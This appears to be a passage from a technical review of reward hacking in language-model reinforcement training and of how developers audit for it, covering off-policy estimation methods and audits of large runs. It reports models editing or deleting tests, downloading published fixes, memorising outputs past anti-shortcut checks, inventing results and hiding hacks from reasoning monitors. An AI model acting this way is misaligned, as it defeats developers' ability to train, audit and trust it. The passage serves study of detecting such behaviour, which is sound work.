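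When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps and later to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps of training on the complete tests, they brought back the faulty ones, and hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. They take the steady score as a sign that the model still knew the exploits but had stopped using them.

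The quick return is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it looks. The simple model predicts that an exploit still present in 3% of rollouts will reach 25% in 25 steps without any hidden knowledge. Either way, a 3% rate is easy to find in 1,000 rollouts, and auditors shouldn't assume that a low but measurable rate after a repair will fade, because it can grow again quickly if the reward allows it.

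### Changes in behaviour outside the task

Learning an exploit can alter behaviour unrelated to the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat in programming tasks by mixing 1% invented documents into its ordinary training text. This alone didn't make the model behave worse on tests of misaligned behaviour. It behaved worse after it learned to hack during reinforcement training, including on tests of sabotage and of pretending to share its developers' aims. The production models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no misalignment on these tests.

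A replication with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found consistent reward hacking, but misalignment beyond the hacking was severe in some tests and slight in others. When training included a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the models learned to hack while their written reasoning claimed to be solving the problem, which would mislead any monitor that relies on the reasoning.

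In Beigi and colleagues' runs, misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming began to rise about 45 steps after the PRIME score did, at roughly the point when hacking took off. If this holds more widely, the start of one exploit can also make clean audit results out of date for behaviour that the auditor had no reason to connect with it.

### How much the starting policy reveals

Prime Intellect's claim that the baseline frequency can predict when a hack emerges holds in a limited sense, since a more frequent exploit will usually take over sooner within one recipe and one kind of exploit. Deng and colleagues' counterexamples don't refute this, because they compare different policies, and their own simulator starts from the initial rates. The simulator predicts well because it also uses the recipe and what it has learned from earlier runs. Without that knowledge, the initial rate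 can mislead badly, as in Wu and Tang's models, where the rate of tampering was high at step 0 and then declined.

Some models rarely hack even when they have the opportunity. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an effort to get 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to hack about 750 programming problems, which offered 26 kinds of exploit and contained hints about them. Across many variations of reinforcement training, the models were very slow to learn to hack, if they learned at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests had missed. Yet Deng and colleagues saw smaller models from the same family hack in most rollouts. The loopholes, problems and training settings all differed, so it is hard to say which of them mattered.

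How risky the starting policy looks also depends on what one measures. EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. When asked to look for exploits, two of the models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen3-32B exploited fewer than 5%. Testing only their ability to find exploits would have made the two models look equally risky and missed this difference in unprompted behavior.

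Almost all of this evidence comes from loopholes that researchers planted or knew about, unlike many of the exploits that developers have found in production runs. This makes prediction easier, because auditors can measure an exploit's starting rate only if they can already recognise it. For known exploits, an auditor with earlier runs in the same environment can probably forecast which training recipes are riskier and, very roughly, when hacking will become dominant. For an auditor with only the starting policy, these results support little more than a forecast of the order in which known exploits will appear.

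## How data from earlier policies mislead an audit

Auditors often have far more rollouts from earlier policies than from the policy they want to audit. Training produces these rollouts and stores them with their rewards, and people may already have labelled some, for example by marking those that contain an exploit. Fresh rollouts take computing time, and labelling them by hand costs much more. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) points out that human labels for language models typically describe an earlier model than the one somebody now wants to evaluate.

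Rollouts from the policy under audit are *on-policy* data. Rollouts from any other policy, including an earlier checkpoint of the same run, are *off-policy* data. An auditor who treats off-policy data as on-policy can make two errors:

- **Missing a new exploit.** Suppose the old policy used an exploit in 1 of 10,000 rollouts and the new one uses it in 20%. A log of 1,000 old rollouts will usually contain no example of it.
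- **Reporting an old dependence.** Suppose the old policy copied a hint from the prompt in 30% of rollouts and the new one does so in 0.5%. The log then makes the new policy look sixty times worse than it is.

Some behaviour can't appear in off-policy data. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) discusses datasets that pair each prompt with two fixed answers and a label for the better one. The model under audit wrote neither answer, so such a dataset can't show how often it would refuse, ask a clarifying question or answer directly. More generally, Razeghi bounds the error using the total variation between the two distributions, which again helps only if the policies are close.

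Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much the choice of data can matter when one audits a reward model. They trained five reward models for the same policy, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. The training sets differed in how many prompts came with comparisons of the policy's own answers and how many with comparisons of other models' answers. A stronger reward model stood in for human judgement. The table gives the share of answer pairs that each reward model ranked correctly:

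| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

The reward model that did best on other models' answers did worst on the policy's own, where it was only 8.7 points better than guessing. The order of the reward models was almost completely reversed between the two sets of answers. Pairs from a single policy may be harder to rank because the answers are more alike, but that can't explain the reversal.

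Razin and colleagues report that reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers and low accuracy on the policy's own trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy on the policy's own answers didn't reliably predict success either. A reward model also has to give clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce, or training makes little progress. All these measurements used the policy before reinforcement training, so the drift of reward models during training would add to the gap in the table.

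### Reweighting old rollouts

The standard correction is importance sampling, which counts each old rollout more or less heavily according to how much more or less probable it has become. Let μ be the old policy, π the policy under audit, and *f*(*y*) equal to 1 if rollout *y* contains the feature of interest and 0 otherwise. The weight of a rollout for prompt *x* is

*w*(*y*) = π(*y* | *x*) / μ(*y* | *x*),

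and the estimated frequency of the feature under the new policy, from *n* old rollouts, is

(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*yᵢ*) *f*(*yᵢ*).

This works because the old policy produces *y* with probability μ(*y* | *x*), which cancels the denominator of the weight, so on average the estimate equals the true frequency under π. The cancellation requires the *support condition*, which is that μ(*y* | *x*) is positive for every rollout that has the feature and that π can produce. A language model that samples from its full distribution satisfies this condition because it gives every text some positive probability, but one that excludes unlikely words when sampling may violate it.

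Even when the support condition holds, a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this problem:

*n*ₑ = *n* / E[*w*²],

where the average is over the old policy's rollouts. Weights always average 1 under the old policy, so *n*ₑ equals *n* if all of them are 1 and shrinks as they become more unequal. In practice, one estimates it from the log as (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

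In the first example above, the exploit went from 0.01% to 20% of rollouts. If all rollouts with the exploit became more probable by the same factor, each has a weight of 0.20/0.0001 = 2,000, and every other rollout has a weight of about 0.8. In 90% of cases, a log of 1,000 old rollouts contains no exploit, so the estimate is 0. If the log contains one exploit, the estimate is 2,000/1,000, or 200%, and with two it is 400%. These estimates average 20%, the correct rate, but no single log can give an estimate near 20%.

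The effective sample size is 1,000/400.6, or about 2.5 rollouts. But an auditor who estimates it from a log without exploits finds that all the weights equal 0.8 and concludes that the effective sample size is the full 1,000. The only sign of the missing exploits is that the weights average 0.8 instead of 1, because a fifth of the new policy's probability belongs to rollouts that the log doesn't contain. Weights in a real log usually vary so much that this shortfall would be hard to notice.

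Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* keeps the estimate below 100%, but the result is still 0 for most logs and at least 71% for the rest. Another common remedy is to cap the weights, which reduces the variance but introduces bias, as Zhang and Zhang (2026) note in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. With a cap of 10, the estimate in the example would be stable, but its average would be 0.1%, or 1/200 of the true value.

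To estimate the 20% with a standard error of 5 points, an auditor would need about 160,000 old rollouts or 64 fresh ones. Adding fresh rollouts to the log and weighting against the mixture also solves the problem, because no weight can exceed 10 if a tenth of the data come from the new policy. But in this example, 100 fresh rollouts and 900 old ones give practically the same precision as the 100 fresh ones alone.

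Importance sampling works much better when the policy has dropped a dependence. In the second example, where copying hints went from 30% to 0.5%, each rollout with a copied hint has a weight of 1/60 and the others have a weight of 1.42. The effective sample size is 71% of the log's size. With 1,000 old rollouts, the estimate is 0.5% with a standard error of 0.02 points, about one-ninth of the standard error from 1,000 fresh rollouts. Old data can therefore be excellent for confirming that a known dependence has weakened, if the auditor can calculate the weights accurately.

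### Why long rollouts make the weights useless

The weight of a text is a product with one factor for each token, the piece of text that a language model writes at each step. Small differences at many tokens can therefore add up to a very uneven set of weights. To see how fast this happens, suppose that the logarithms of the factors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Over *T* tokens, the logarithm of the weight has variance *T*σ². Since the weights average 1, the mean of their squares is exp(*T*σ²), and the effective share of the sample is

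*n*ₑ/*n* = exp(−*T*σ²).

| Standard deviation per token (σ) | *T* = 100 | *T* = 1,000 | *T* = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 67% | 19% |
| 0.05 | 78% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |

A σ of 0.05 means that the new policy typically makes a token about 5% more or less probable than the earlier policy did. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a log of 10,000 rollouts from the earlier policy is then equivalent to about 820 rollouts from the new one, or to less than one if σ doubles to 0.1.

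Real weights can be even more uneven than this calculation assumes. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained the model Qwen3-1.7B on number puzzles for 40 steps, using only rollouts from its initial version. They weighted each token separately, which avoids long products, but the effective share of the tokens still fell below one half at step 11. A normal distribution with the same mean would have reached that point at step 14. The share fell sooner because a small number of tokens had changed far more than the rest. If a single token has an effective share of one half, ten independent tokens together have a share of about 0.1%.

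The probabilities may also be inaccurate. Training systems commonly use one program to generate text quickly and another to update the network, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same network. When Li and colleagues ran the generating program at reduced numerical precision in one of their set-ups, the difference was only about 0.02 per token on a logarithmic scale and stayed nearly constant during training. Over long answers, it reached 8.9, a factor of more than 7,000 in the probability of the whole answer. An auditor should therefore use the probabilities that the generating program recorded at the time, because recomputing them later with another program could badly distort the weights.

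### Using importance sampling to look for rare exploits

Importance sampling doesn't have to start from an old log. One can also build a second policy that produces exploits often, then correct for how rarely the audited policy would do the same. EleutherAI's attempt to measure rare exploits worked like this:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on programming problems with exploitative solutions but no reasoning. This copy is the donor.
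2. Let the donor write reasoning and solutions for the problems. Its reasoning generally announces an intention to exploit the tests.
3. Take the first few words of that reasoning and let the audited model continue from there.
4. Count the exploits, and weight each one by the probability of the opening words under the audited model divided by their probability under the donor.

EleutherAI compared the estimates with the exploit rates that it measured by sampling directly from the audited model:

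| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates are between about 60 and 100,000 times too low, mainly because the donor's openings mention exploits from the start, whereas most early exploits grew out of ordinary reasoning. The donor could in principle have written those ordinary openings too, so the support condition wasn't obviously violated. But it almost never did, so the estimate left out the most common route to an exploit. The later estimates exceed 100% because, as in the worked example, a few large weights can add up to more than the whole.

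The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level, although the test it passed in all 16 cases was easy. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints, and the line's slope predicted with an AUC of 1.00 which exploits would pass a 10% rate. The AUC was 0.82 with openings from a donor based on an unrelated model, and 0.52, hardly better than guessing, with openings another language model wrote on request. This suggests that the openings must resemble the audited model's own writing.

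Between two checkpoints, the estimate and the measured rate can move in opposite directions. From checkpoint 6 to checkpoint 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose by half. An auditor could reasonably treat a rising estimate as a reason to look more closely, but a low estimate doesn't rule out an exploit.

### States that only one of the policies reaches

An auditor can reuse old states instead of old behaviour by giving the new policy the beginning of an old rollout and examining what it does next. This avoids the long products, because the auditor looks at only one action or a short continuation. But the new policy may never reach that state by itself.

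In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) studied how such states affect training. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the exploit experiments, typically makes about four updates with each batch of rollouts. Tian and colleagues instead made 1,024 updates to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one very large batch. With loose limits on the size of the token weights, accuracy improved quickly and then collapsed.

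They traced the collapse to answers that had scored below their group's average. Training makes such answers less probable, and eventually some token in an answer would be less than a ten-thousandth as probable as when the old policy wrote it. Excluding these tokens from training didn't prevent the collapse. Excluding the *later* tokens of the same answers did. The explanation is that the new policy's chance of reaching a position, relative to the old policy's, is the product of all the earlier token ratios:

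*R*ₜ₋₁ = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρₜ₋₁, where ρⱼ = π(*yⱼ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁) / μ(*yⱼ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁).

One tiny ratio makes *R* tiny at every later position, even if all the later ratios are close to 1.

Comparing two policies token by token can also mislead an auditor. Suppose that an answer has 500 tokens, and that the new policy gives the tenth token 0.0001 times the probability the old policy gave it, but gives every other token the same probability as before. The policies look almost identical because they agree on 499 of the 500 tokens, yet the new policy is 10,000 times less likely to reach any of the last 490 positions in this answer. If the auditor finds a shortcut there, the network might take it on reaching that point, but the shortcut hardly affects the policy's actual behaviour.

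Old rollouts can still be good training data. Tian and colleagues excluded the harmful answers, trained on only four large batches, and matched or beat ordinary GRPO in average accuracy for four of five models, in about a third less time. But as with the replay buffers in the maze experiments, this success does not show that an auditor can rely on old data, because an audit needs data that represent what the policy does.

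The opposite problem arises when the new policy reaches states that the old one didn't. Li and colleagues observed this in the runs where all rollouts came from the initial model. Although they used a correction that combined weighting with other safeguards, two of three runs collapsed by step 40. Accuracy in those two runs fell below that of the untrained model, and the answers were only about 26 tokens long.

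The researchers had been monitoring the runs by comparing their next-token probabilities with those of ordinary on-policy runs, always on text from the initial model. On this measure, the collapsed runs looked like runs that were still learning. The problem became visible in the new policy's own answers. Li and colleagues calculated how much the log probability of each token in these answers had increased since the start of training. They then calculated the share of the total increase that came from tokens to which the initial model had given a probability below 0.001. This share, which they call the *off-support share*, was about 90% at the two collapses and at most 14% before them.

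The change had therefore begun after openings that the initial model almost never wrote. Even careful reweighting of the initial model's rollouts would not have revealed it, because they contained almost none of the relevant states. In three runs, Li and colleagues updated the sampling model when the effective share of the tokens fell below one half. Each run needed only one such update in 40 steps, the off-support share stayed at or below 11%, and none of the runs collapsed.

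Across all checkpoints of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, measurements on the old text still tracked the loss of accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.80 for the off-support share. The runs were also short and used only one kind of puzzle, and the model lost an ability instead of learning an exploit. But an audit on old text would also miss an exploit that starts in states the old policy doesn't reach, and Li and colleagues needed only 256 fresh answers to calculate the off-support share for a run.

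### Logs that mix several policies

So far, the old rollouts have come from one known policy. The log of a large training run is often harder to interpret because it may mix rollouts from several policies. Generating text is slow, so in *asynchronous* training, one set of machines keeps generating rollouts while another updates the network without waiting for them. A training batch may therefore contain rollouts from several earlier versions of the network.

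A single answer can also have more than one author. Some systems install new weights while the model is still writing, so that version 200 may begin an answer and version 203 may finish it. If *v*(*t*) is the version that wrote token *t*, the probability of the answer is

π_*v*(1)(*y*₁ | *x*) × π_*v*(2)(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × π_*v*(*T*)(*y*_*T* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_*T*−1).

No checkpoint has this distribution. To calculate a correct weight, the auditor needs the policy version and recorded probability for every token, not just a date or step number for the whole answer.

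How much this matters depends on the delay. In a test of asynchronous training, Li and colleagues let the sampling model lag by at most four versions, and the average token came from 2.85 versions earlier. Suppose an exploit's odds grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, as in the simple model of exploit growth, and the current policy uses it in 20% of rollouts. A delay of 2.85 steps lowers the logged rate to about 16%, which is tolerable for most audits. A delay of 64 steps would lower it to 0.06%.

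Pooling rollouts from a long stretch of training has a similar effect. In the simple model, the exploit rose from 0.01% to about half of all rollouts over 97 steps. An auditor who drew rollouts evenly from all those steps would find the exploit in about 8% of them. That figure is a correct average for the period, but it is too high for most of the checkpoints and far too low for the last one.

How training systems select rollouts can distort a log further. Li and colleagues list two common practices that make a batch's contents depend on the outcome: filtering answers by reward and postponing long answers to a later batch. If developers postpone long answers, the short answers in a batch tend to come from newer policy versions than the long ones. An auditor who compares them could mistake a change in the policy over time for an effect of length.

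Reward filters can hide an exploit completely. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments, training kept only groups of answers with mixed rewards, because a group whose answers all earn the same reward gives no information about which is better. Suppose a policy exploits a faulty test in every attempt on one problem in five and has mixed results on the others. The exploit accounts for 20% of all rollouts, but every group containing it has uniform rewards, so the filter removes them all from the log. An exploit that is still spreading would appear in such a log, then disappear once it worked every time. Auditors therefore need the rollouts from before the filter.

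### Reusing old labels with new rollouts

All these problems concern old rollouts. Often, however, the label is the expensive part, and an auditor can generate new rollouts cheaply and try to reuse only the old labels. This is the best case for off-policy evaluation, and Xiang and colleagues developed OTROPE for it. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Collect old answers with human labels and new answers without them.
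2. Grade both sets automatically, for example with several small language models.
3. Convert every answer, together with its prompt, into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
4. Choose weights for the old answers so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new ones. The measure of closeness comes from optimal transport. It is the smallest total distance over which one would have to move the weight of one set to turn it into the other.
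5. Take the automatic grader's average score for the new answers and add the weighted average of its errors on the old ones.

With *g* for the human label, *ĝ* for the automatic grade, *n* old answers *yᵢ* and *N* new answers *zⱼ*, the estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ *ĝ*(*zⱼ*) + Σ *wᵢ* (*g*(*yᵢ*) − *ĝ*(*yᵢ*)).

The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so no single answer can count 2,000 times. The method also doesn't need the probability of any text, so auditors can use it on models they can reach only through a company's interface. An accurate automatic grader makes the choice of weights less important, and good weights can compensate for a poor grader if its errors are similar on similar texts.

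Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on two collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and RewardBench 2. The task was to estimate how often people would prefer a new model's answers to those of a pool of opponents. On Chatbot Arena, the old labels were for answers from Koala-13B, a much weaker model than the two new ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points. "Unweighted correction" means that every old answer counts equally in step 5.

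| New policy | Importance sampling | Unweighted correction | OTROPE | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (Chatbot Arena) | 27.2 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | 41.4 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | 27.3 | 13.9 | 10.3 | 5.85 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers (RewardBench 2) | 26.3 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 5.71 |

OTROPE's error for GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose true win rate was 60.7%, was 1 point, a strong result for labels from a different model. Importance sampling was at a disadvantage here because the researchers couldn't access the models' probabilities and had to estimate the weights with a classifier. OTROPE was less accurate on RewardBench 2, where its error also varied a lot between repetitions.

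An auditor can check the coverage ratio in the last column without any new labels. For each new answer, the ratio is the distance to the nearest old answer divided by the distance to the nearest other new answer. A ratio near 1 means the old answers cover that region about as densely as the new ones do. No new answer on Chatbot Arena had a ratio above 2, but about 94% of those on RewardBench 2 did, which correctly suggested that the RewardBench 2 estimates deserved less trust.

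The average distance from a new answer to the nearest old one was similar in both collections, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The ratios differ mainly because the new answers on RewardBench 2 were much closer to each other (0.16, compared with 0.87). One possible reason is that the same answer is compared with several others there. An auditor should therefore remove near-duplicates first, then look at both distances, not just their ratio.

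Good average coverage also doesn't protect against a rare exploit. If 1% of the new rollouts contain one, they barely affect the average ratio, so the individual rollouts with the highest ratios are more informative and are sensible candidates for fresh labels. Some exploits may not produce high ratios, though. Two programs can be almost identical in wording and purpose except that one has an extra line that disables the tests. Their embeddings would probably be close together, but a grader could be right about one and wrong about the other, which breaks the assumption that similar texts have similar errors. If the old labels contain no example of the exploit, step 5 has no error to correct, whatever the weights.

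OTROPE is thus better suited to tracking a policy's average quality than to detecting new ways the policy cheats. Xiang and colleagues have tested it only on single answers to fixed prompts. They leave for future work longer interactions, in which each action changes the next state.

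## What repeated audits of large training runs have found

Training produces new rollouts at every step, so developers can audit the current policy as often as their resources allow instead of relying on old rollouts. Several developers have described doing this in large runs. These runs cover many more environments than the controlled experiments on the onset of hacking, and nobody planted the exploits in them.

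### Searching for exploits before training

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the electronics company Xiaomi trained two language models, the larger with about a trillion parameters. Programming made up 68% of the tasks. In a typical programming task, the model receives a software project with a known bug and earns a reward if its repair passes a set of tests. In early experiments, the model sometimes looked up the fix that the project's developers had already published, for example in a newer release, and a copied fix passes the tests just as one the model worked out itself would.

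The researchers therefore deleted leftover solutions from the environments and blocked access to outside sources. They then had a separate "hack agent" search for remaining exploits. It started from known examples and found many routes that the researchers had never seen the model use. They kept closing these routes and rerunning the agent until it found no successful exploit in any environment.

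Such a search helps find exploits too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary rollouts, because an agent looking for them may find one within a few attempts. However, the hack agent's rollouts are off-policy, so a failed search shows only that one agent, with its own abilities and starting examples, found nothing. The policy in training may become more capable or try something else. Xiaomi's researchers expected this and kept auditing rollouts throughout training.

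*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a run at the company General Reasoning that trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as an organisation. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others, and all copies share one policy and one collective reward. The researchers audited their environments before training, but they first found many kinds of exploit in the training rollouts rather than in the code.

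Some of the flaws were in public environments. In an open coding environment from the MiMo project, 519 of 2,698 tasks (19%) still contained the implementation that the model was supposed to write, which is a well-known kind of leak. It is unclear whether Xiaomi's hack agent had screened these tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how much its search missed.

### Looking for exploits in training rollouts

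Zarov and colleagues repeated their audit every one to three days. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions, or attempts at a task, spread over 147 environments. For each session, they extracted the results of the model's actions, the rewards and any errors, then ran four kinds of check:

- **Rules that should always hold.** A session shouldn't end twice, for example, or receive an infinite reward.
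- **Technical failures.** They measured how many sessions each environment lost to crashes and similar faults.
- **Signs of known exploits.** They searched the model's commands and their output for patterns such as attempts to read the grader's files.
- **Suspicious scores.** They looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed what the three best sessions in each environment had produced and checked what it did.

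They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

A search for signs of known exploits can miss new ones, as can any audit with a fixed list of features. The check on scores can expose an exploit that nobody has described yet. In one environment, the model had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that reported an error for every input earned 28.74 points, 75% of the best honest result, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In a graphics environment, the correct result was a failure in 93% of the visible test cases of one type. Programs that always returned a failure for that type got the three highest scores, between 0.71 and 0.76, while the best honest program scored 0.37. The check would probably miss an exploit that earns varied and unremarkable scores.

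The table lists the exploitable flaws that the researchers repaired. An environment can appear in more than one row.

| Kind of flaw | Environments with at least one repair |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages reveal the answer, the grading criteria or the hidden tests | 60 |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 |
| The model's program hands the work to existing software | 15 |
| The solution is available in the project's history or online, or the model can alter what the grader trusts | 14 |
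| The reward itself is badly designed, for example because it grows with the number of actions | 11 |
| The model's program stores the answers to public test cases | 2 |

The researchers made 305 repairs in 114 environments, including fixes for technical faults. These are counts of flaws rather than hacks, so like G-AUDIT's rankings, they show which shortcuts were available but not which ones the policy used.

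Technical faults can also create confounders. If a grader times out on large programs and gives them a reward of 0, program size becomes correlated with low reward, and training discourages large programs even when they work. Zarov and colleagues consider these false zeros worse than lost sessions, which developers can repeat or leave out.

Other confounders were present before reinforcement training began. In an environment for betting on past cricket matches, the model's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with the 57.5% that accurate market odds would imply. This is consistent with the model remembering match results from its earlier training on text, and closing a leak in the environment wouldn't remove that knowledge.

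Even 10,000 sessions may be too few for so many environments. They average only 68 per environment, so an exploit that occurs in 1% of one environment's sessions has a 50% chance of not appearing in that round. With 100,000 sessions, the average is 680 and the chance falls to about 0.1%. The total number of sessions is therefore a poor measure of how sensitive the audit is in any one environment.

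For constant answers, the researchers also found a test that doesn't depend on rollouts. They wrote trivial programs that always accept, always reject or return nothing, and checked that each scored approximately zero. One scoring rule had multiplied the share of valid cases accepted by the share of invalid cases rejected. Always rejecting earns 0 × 1 = 0 under this rule, but flipping a coin earns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In a simulation, a coin-flipping program scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a genuine but incomplete solution. Youden's *J*, one of the replacements that the researchers used for such rules, is

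*J* = share of valid cases accepted + share of invalid cases rejected − 1.

Always rejecting gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and flipping a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. The result depends only on the tasks and the grader, so it stays valid however much the policy changes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5 describes a much larger review, covering about 1.5 million rollouts from the final phase of reinforcement training, in thousands of environments. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, summarised the rollouts in stages. Claude models also read about 400 of them in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

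The clearest problem was that Claude gave confident answers that its reasoning didn't support. It sometimes used cues in a problem to guess what kind of question it was or what the grader wanted. In one visual puzzle, it guessed B because that seemed to be the usual answer to such puzzles, then justified the choice with a geometric analysis it hadn't done. Relying on the puzzle's familiar look is a shortcut, like detecting the chest drain.

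Anthropic also found cases of Claude editing or deleting tests, inventing results and working around restrictions, but it doesn't report how often each occurred. Because the review covers the final phase of training, it can't establish when these behaviours began. An automatic screening of 15% of the reinforcement-training transcripts was broader, but the main findings still describe behaviour without giving its onset or growth rate.

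### What happens after a repair

After several of the repairs in the Avalon run, the same exploit returned in another form. Some programming environments had included the project's later history, from which the model could recover the published fix. After Zarov and colleagues removed that history from one of them, a later audit found that the model had downloaded the project or the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. These sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and accounted for 87% of all the reward in the sample. In another environment, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from sessions with such downloads.

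Beigi and colleagues had seen the same displacement in their controlled experiment. Here too, testing only the closed route would have made the repair look successful.

The Avalon run also shows that an agent can exploit a test meant to catch shortcuts. In one environment, the model had to write a compiler, which translates programs into a form a computer can run. To catch compilers that merely stored the right outputs, the environment changed the names and spacing in the test programs before grading. This resembles the image audits that break the link between a confounder and the answer. But one agent stored the outputs in a form that these changes didn't affect. Its table matched all 518 altered programs and earned 1,247 points, while the best honest score was 289.

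The researchers then made deeper changes to the test programs, and the table failed in 98.6% of cases. They consider generating new programs for each attempt the only complete solution. A frozen X-ray model can't adapt to the altered images in an audit, but here the altered programs were part of the reward, so any form of the shortcut that survived the changes earned more reward than doing the task as intended.

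Some safeguards had never worked. One family of environments required a program written from scratch, and a restriction was supposed to stop the program from running existing software. The restriction failed to start, and the grader silently ran the program without it. The researchers discovered this when a server supposedly written in one programming language turned out to launch another server written in a different one. They now check how such a program is built before they run it. They generally advise enforcing the property that matters, such as "written from scratch", because a policy blocked from one route often finds another. However, some stricter checks also blocked legitimate programs.

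A model may also keep attempting an exploit where it no longer works. During internal use, an intermediate version of Claude Opus 5 tried to search the web from a closed environment, using a method similar to one that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had exploited in some training environments. The attempt failed because this environment lacked that weakness, so a count of successful exploits would have missed it.

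It is harder to show that a repair *caused* the next exploit. The policy in the Avalon run kept learning while the researchers worked on the environments, so it might have started downloading fixes anyway. To tell which explanation was right, they would have had to train a copy of the policy from the same checkpoint in the unrepaired environment. That would be expensive, and with so many repairs it would soon be unclear which ones to leave out. The reported checkpoints end at step 200, so the 305 repairs amount to about three for every two training steps, which means the environments changed almost as continuously as the policy did.

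### What a low rate of confirmed hacks means

Xiaomi reports that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts throughout training for both models. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, so 2% would be about 500 hacks per step if the percentage covers all rollouts. To confirm hacks, a language model grader compared the attempts at a programming task and looked for evidence that the policy had depended on an outside or leaked answer. A program that passed weak tests in some other way wouldn't necessarily count.

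The grader's findings also changed the training. Whenever it confirmed a hack, the reward for that rollout became zero before the algorithm calculated the advantages. This should reduce the kinds of hack that the grader can recognise, but it may not be enough on difficult tasks. Suppose that a share *q* of the attempts at a task currently earns a reward of 1, that an exploit always passes the tests, and that the grader catches it with probability *c*. While the exploit is still rare, its average advantage is

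(1 − *c*) − *q*.

If the policy solves half of its attempts honestly, training discourages the exploit once the grader catches more than half of the hacks. If the policy solves only 5% honestly, the grader has to catch more than 95%. If it catches 90%, the exploit's average advantage is 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05, so training still reinforces it. An exploit that the grader never recognises earns the full reward and is not counted. The low rate is therefore good evidence that the recognised hacks remained uncommon, but other exploits could have become more common without changing it.

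The grader compared groups that contained both passing and failing attempts. If all 16 attempts at a task had copied the same leaked answer and passed, the group would apparently never have reached the grader. Reward filters can keep an exploit out of logs in the same way.

The researchers did compare training with and without the grader, but only in smaller runs of the smaller model on programming tasks. Without the grader, policies increasingly adopted dubious workarounds, such as suppressing errors, relaxing checks and changing settings just for the evaluation, whereas with it they tended to write smaller, more precise repairs. So the grader probably improved behaviour beyond the hacks it was built to confirm. Because the 2% figure comes from training with the grader in place, it doesn't show how often the policy would have hacked without it.

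Rates are also hard to compare between models because the monitor changes. Liu and Hu (2026), who compiled what Anthropic's model cards report about reward hacking, describe a recurring practice of using the best current model to monitor the training of the next one. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a role in the review of Claude Opus 5. A better monitor finds more hacks, so the reported rate can rise even when the true rate falls. If the first monitor catches 30% of hacks and the second catches 90%, a fall in the true rate from 4% to 2% would be reported as a rise from 1.2% to 1.8%. A developer could remove this effect by running both monitors on the same rollouts.

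The number of transcripts reviewed also changes between audits. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts for that model, compared with 1.5 million for Claude Opus 5. A rare behaviour may therefore first appear in the later review just because that review is larger.

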